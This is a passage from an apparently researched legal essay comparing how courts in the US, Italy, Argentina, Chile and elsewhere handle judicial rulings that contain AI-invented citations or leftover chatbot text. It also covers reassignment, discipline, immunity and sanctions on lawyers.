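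On 22 October 2026 a three-judge panel vacated the injunction, sent the case back and told the district's chief judge to assign it to another judge. Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which sets out those orders and attributes the reassignment to "extraordinarily grave errors". She therefore backed the remedy without joining the opinion's harsher passages. In her short concurrence, which Hot Air reproduces, she asked for a fuller look at the statute and stressed that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate. The panel did not decide whether H.B. 1193 is constitutional.

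### AI error and ordinary legal error in the opinion

The injunction would probably have been overturned even if every case it cited had been real. The plaintiffs wanted the court to block parts of the law for everyone before the state had enforced it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute about state regulation of social media, the U.S. Supreme Court held that before judges do this on First Amendment grounds, they must first work out everything the law covers, then decide whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. If a law covers ten kinds of classroom activity and violates free speech in two of them, the judge should not normally block it for the other eight.

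Stieber (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* that Wingate treated this test as a "supposed" formality. He thought the plaintiffs had met it by naming books and programmes they considered "arguably on the chopping block". The panel also faulted him for citing only two First Amendment cases and for reasoning on vagueness that consisted largely of a remark about the law's sharp teeth. According to PJ Media, the panel added that he had got the law of injunctions backwards. Judges were already making these kinds of mistakes long before chatbots were available to them.

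Smith suggested that Wingate's "AI agent" might have done the legal analysis too, but this seems to be a jibe. Wingate's letter describes using AI only for the first restraining order, and nothing Smith cites shows that software wrote the injunction.

AI mattered much more to the decision to assign a new judge. The Fifth Circuit asks whether the first judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views that proved wrong, whether a new judge would protect the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste more effort than it is worth. Passages in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) show how the panel answered. Wingate had cut the invented facts from his order without explaining why it should stand without them, which suggested that he would keep his conclusion whatever happened to the evidence. Smith also thought embarrassment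 might tempt Wingate to prove his first view right. The panel reasoned that its own account of the statute would limit the wasted effort by saving the new judge some work.

Embarrassment is a weak reason to remove a judge, since any judge whom a higher court criticises harshly might feel it, and most of them get their cases back. Wingate's handling of the error is a stronger reason. If he had marked the first order as withdrawn, listed the false material and reconsidered the result without it, the panel would have had little reason to doubt that he could reconsider it again. A judge who had misapplied *Moody* but cited only real cases would probably have kept the case. *Jackson Federation* is therefore good authority for removing a judge who replaces false findings without explanation, but much weaker authority for vacating an order merely because it cites a nonexistent case.

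The immediate harm fell on the plaintiffs, who had not written the false order. After the ruling they had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused. They would probably have lost the injunction over *Moody* anyway, but a party whose only problem is the judge's AI error deserves better. For such a party, an appeals court can delay the effect of its decision for a few weeks so that the new judge has time to issue a sound order if the evidence supports one.

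### Chatbot text left in judgments

Courts in Italy and Argentina have dealt with rulings that showed traces of AI but no known false authority. A company lost a civil case in Oristano, Sardinia, and found a chatbot's reply in the judgment: "Perfect. I'll build you the reasons paragraph in the style of a judgment." The chatbot added that the paragraph would match the approach the user wanted to adopt. The company appealed, and in the summer of 2026 the Court of Appeal in Cagliari upheld the judgment.

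The appeal judges accepted that the Oristano judge had obviously used generative AI for drafting. La Verità's *Giudice usa l’Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* quotes them as saying this did not show that he had delegated the interpretation, evaluation or decision that Italian law reserves for a judge. The reply gives them some support, since a user who had an "approach" had presumably thought about the case. UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI* reports that the company has appealed to Italy's highest court, where its lawyers plan to argue that pasting the exchange into a judgment was a serious error. Their argument would be stronger if they could identify a mistake in the paragraph.

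Massimo Orlando, who heads the Cagliari court, compares AI to a human assistant whose preparatory work the judge must examine critically, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga*. That is a sensible standard, but the leftover reply is evidence that the judge did not meet it. If he had reread the finished judgment, he would very likely have noticed a chatbot offering to write it. This suggests that he signed a text he had not read through. It does not prove that he never considered the reasons, because he may have read the paragraph in the chat window before copying it.

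In the Argentine case, a criminal judge in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, sentenced a man in June 2025 to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence appealed. The three appeal judges, Estefanía, Zacchino and Dal Verme, found a sentence in the middle of the judge's reasons that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". In October 2025 they annulled both the judgment and the trial, although neither side had asked them to.

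The appeal judges gave several reasons for annulling the conviction, summarised in Elonce's *Anularon una condena porque un juez usó inteligencia artificial*. They could not tell which parts of the reasoning came from the judge and which from the AI. He seemed to have asked for a text without citations, which weakened the grounds of the decision. He also appeared to have given the tool sensitive data without removing names. Chubut's courts allow judges to use AI under a binding protocol, and the appeal judges checked his conduct against it.

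The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court reversed it. Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar* explains the court's view that review should cover a judge's published reasons, while his reading, tools and working methods are part of his private deliberation. An annulment also requires a real violation of rights and concrete harm to a party, and the court found neither. It sent the case back for other appeal judges to decide the defence's original arguments, none of which any court had ruled on in the nine months since the conviction.

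The highest court was right about the remedy. Even if the software had written all of point IV, a new trial would have made the victims and witnesses testify again to fix a fault in a document. The appeal judges could have told the trial judge to rewrite that part from the trial record, with citations. But the reversal leaves a gap, because appeal judges who examine only the written reasons will not catch a judge who adopted plausible ones without considering them.

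Annulment is easier to defend when a ruling contains false content. In 2026, an appeal court in Azul, Buenos Aires province, annulled a family court's ruling because it rested on false citations, according to Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia*.

In a more troubling case from Chile, a chamber of the Santiago Court of Appeals signed a ruling on 6 October 2026 about an unpaid promissory note for $54,573, with the instructions to the software still in the text. La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026) quotes the instructions, which told the software that it was an appeals judge and had to write the reasons for "[rejecting/granting]" the appeal. Nobody had deleted either word. The judges may have decided the case first and specified the outcome elsewhere in the instructions. If they did not specify it, the software may have chosen who won. A higher court would need to see the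 rest of the prompt to tell which happened.

### Who decided, whether it mattered, and trust

The Cagliari judges asked who had decided the case. That question is central to the judge's duty, but the answer depends heavily on who has to prove it. The Cagliari court left the company to prove that the judge had delegated the decision to AI, which it could hardly do without his or her chat history. The appeal judges in Esquel in effect required proof that the judge had done his own reasoning, which he could hardly have supplied. The question is easiest to answer when the judge has been open about using AI. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court (judgment T-323) considered a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs in which the judge had quoted his questions to ChatGPT and its answers. The court let the ruling stand because he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT.

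It is easier to establish whether the error mattered, at least when the ruling contains something false, because a court can look up a case or search the record for an affidavit. By this test, the phrases from Oristano and Esquel did no harm, but the Azul ruling had to be set aside. The test does not detect rulings whose reasons are sound but were never considered by a judge.

The Fifth Circuit also considered public trust when it chose a new judge. That is reasonable when a judge has hidden an error, since the parties may doubt whatever he does next. But public trust is a poor test of whether a ruling should stand, because the attention an error receives does not reflect the harm it causes. A chatbot's greeting in an Italian judgment was reported in Poland and Ukraine, while a wrong payment date in a debt judgment might go unreported even though it may harm the debtor more.

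It seems best for a higher court to ask first whether the error affected the outcome, because the court can check that. If the ruling's text suggests that nobody read it before it was signed, the court should also require a judge to decide the question again, even if the published reasons look sound. The court's trust in the original judge should mainly affect whether that judge or another one decides it.

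### Complaints, discipline and immunity

None of these remedies punishes the judge. Robinson notes that the Fifth Circuit did not sanction Wingate, and an appeals court would not normally sanction a judge, because discipline follows a separate procedure.

In the American federal courts, anyone may file a complaint about a judge under a 1980 statute. The chief judge of the region's appeals court reads it first and can dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling, which stops losing parties from using complaints as a second appeal. A complaint that an order cites a fake case might well fail under this rule. A complaint that the judge signed a draft without reading it, or misled the parties about how an error arose, concerns his conduct and should have a better chance. His fellow judges can at most reprimand him, stop giving him new cases for a time, or ask him to retire, because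 only Congress can remove him, by impeachment.

Most state judges answer to a conduct commission, which can usually seek suspension or removal. Its investigators can also ask questions that a losing party cannot. The American Bar Association's model code requires judges to cooperate with disciplinary bodies. The Oklahoma judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT. An appellate court would have seen the two nonexistent cases in his order but might never have learned where they came from. He drafted the order himself, so the question for a commission is his own competence. For Wingate and Neals, whose staff used the tools, the main question is whether they supervised properly.

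In Quebec, the newspaper La Presse reported on a judge's ruling that cited nonexistent cases. A complaint there would go to the Canadian Judicial Council or to the province's own council, depending on whether the federal or provincial government appointed the judge. Neither body can change a ruling, so the losing party would still need to appeal. Quebec's later guidelines on AI may prevent similar rulings but give that party no remedy.

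Discipline can stall even when a higher court has criticised the ruling. In 2025 Italy's highest court found that Turin's Court of Appeal, in a tax case, had cited the highest court's judgments inaccurately and credited them with principles they didn't contain. Il Giornale's *Sentenze e ChatGpt, il Csm non fa nulla sul giudice copione* reported that the judges' governing council could not act until it received a formal charge, and had not received one. Nobody had shown that AI was involved, but a disciplinary body shouldn't need proof of that, because a judge who cites principles a court never stated has failed to check them, whatever their source. Brazil's National Council of Justice moved faster in 2023, when it opened an inquiry into a federal judge over precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

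Grassley's inquiry produced more information than the litigation had. Mississippi's lawyers had asked Wingate for an explanation and got none, whereas the senator received one 15 days after writing. But senators vote on judges' budgets and can try to remove them from office, and Grassley was asking about an order that had blocked a politically contested law. A legislator can safely ask how a false citation got into a ruling and what the court has done to prevent another. If he asks why the judge ruled as he did, judges may start to consider how legislators will react when they decide cases. It would be better for the courts to publish explanations of such errors themselves.

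In the United States, a party harmed by a faulty ruling normally cannot sue the judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him. Judges lose this immunity only if they act outside their judicial role or entirely without jurisdiction, and a judge who signs an order without reading it does neither. Nearly every case leaves at least one party angry, and the rule protects judges from their lawsuits. As a result, a party who appeals to remove an invented precedent usually bears the cost of the appeal, unless the opponent's lawyer introduced the precedent.

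Some of the consequences may fall on junior staff. Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over his clerk's conduct but did not say what it was. In the same letter, he accepted that it was his own job to ensure the cases in his orders were real.

### Why lawyers pay and judges do not

Lawyers who cite invented cases often face a penalty within months. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which also removed Wingate, fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief that AI had largely written and she had not verified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026).

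A federal judge in northern Mississippi went further that June, in *Withers v. Aberdeen*, where lawyers on both sides had cited fake cases. Lat (2026), in *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)*, reports that she fined the two lawyers who had prepared the filings $2,500 and $3,500, removed them from the case and barred them from her district's courts for two years. She also removed two local lawyers who had signed the filings without reviewing them, and fined them $1,000 each. What these two did is very close to a judge signing a clerk's draft without reading it.

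La Verità reports that Italy's national lawyers' association has complained of a double standard. Italian courts have ordered lawyers to pay for grossly careless filings that cited invented judgments, and the association's secretary called the Cagliari decision plainly contradictory. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Oristano judge left chatbot text in his judgment but apparently invented no authority. The comparison fits the Turin ruling better, because that ruling misstated the law much as a careless brief would.

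The best reason for treating judges more gently than lawyers is judicial independence. If a government or a panel of senior judges could fine a judge for a bad ruling, she might avoid rulings they disliked. Penalising a lawyer does not put the court's fairness in doubt, because lawyers are supposed to take a side. But independence protects a judge's view of the law and the evidence, and whether *Cousins* exists is not a matter of opinion. A disciplinary body could penalise a judge for failing to look it up without considering who should have won.

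Appeals correct judges' errors, but this does not justify holding judges less accountable than lawyers, because judges can correct lawyers' errors too, usually sooner and more cheaply. A fake case in a brief does little harm if the judge catches it, whereas an order that relies on one binds the parties from the day the judge signs it. Lawyers also gain from fake cases that support their side, while judges rarely do, which is a reason to treat dishonesty by lawyers severely but does not excuse carelessness by judges.

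The fines may also matter less than they appear to. Suppose that fully checking a brief takes a lawyer five hours, which she could bill elsewhere at $300 an hour, and that courts catch one in ten unchecked briefs with false citations. She saves $1,500 by skipping the check, and her expected fine is $250. If fines deter her at all, it is mostly because the court publishes her name and her clients read it. Wingate has had more of that publicity than almost any fined lawyer, so the gap between his punishment and theirs is narrower than the fines suggest. Publicity may deter a judge less, however, because he is appointed for life and has no clients to lose.

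Courts tend to punish lawyers most severely for dishonesty or indifference about the error. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose brief contained invented police witnesses, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline. The justices complained of his lack of remorse and of concern for his client, according to International Business Times' *New Mexico Lawyer Fined $5,000 and Held in Contempt*. Two months later Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about four invented cases, neglecting clients and making other false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

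Disciplinary bodies could treat judges in much the same way. A published correction is probably enough for a first mistake that the judge corrects openly. A judge who conceals the error, or repeats it after a warning, should get a public reprimand, and one who habitually lets software decide cases should be removed from office. On that scale, Neals's prompt withdrawal would count in his favour, and Wingate's refusal to restore the original order would count against him more than his clerk's use of Perplexity.
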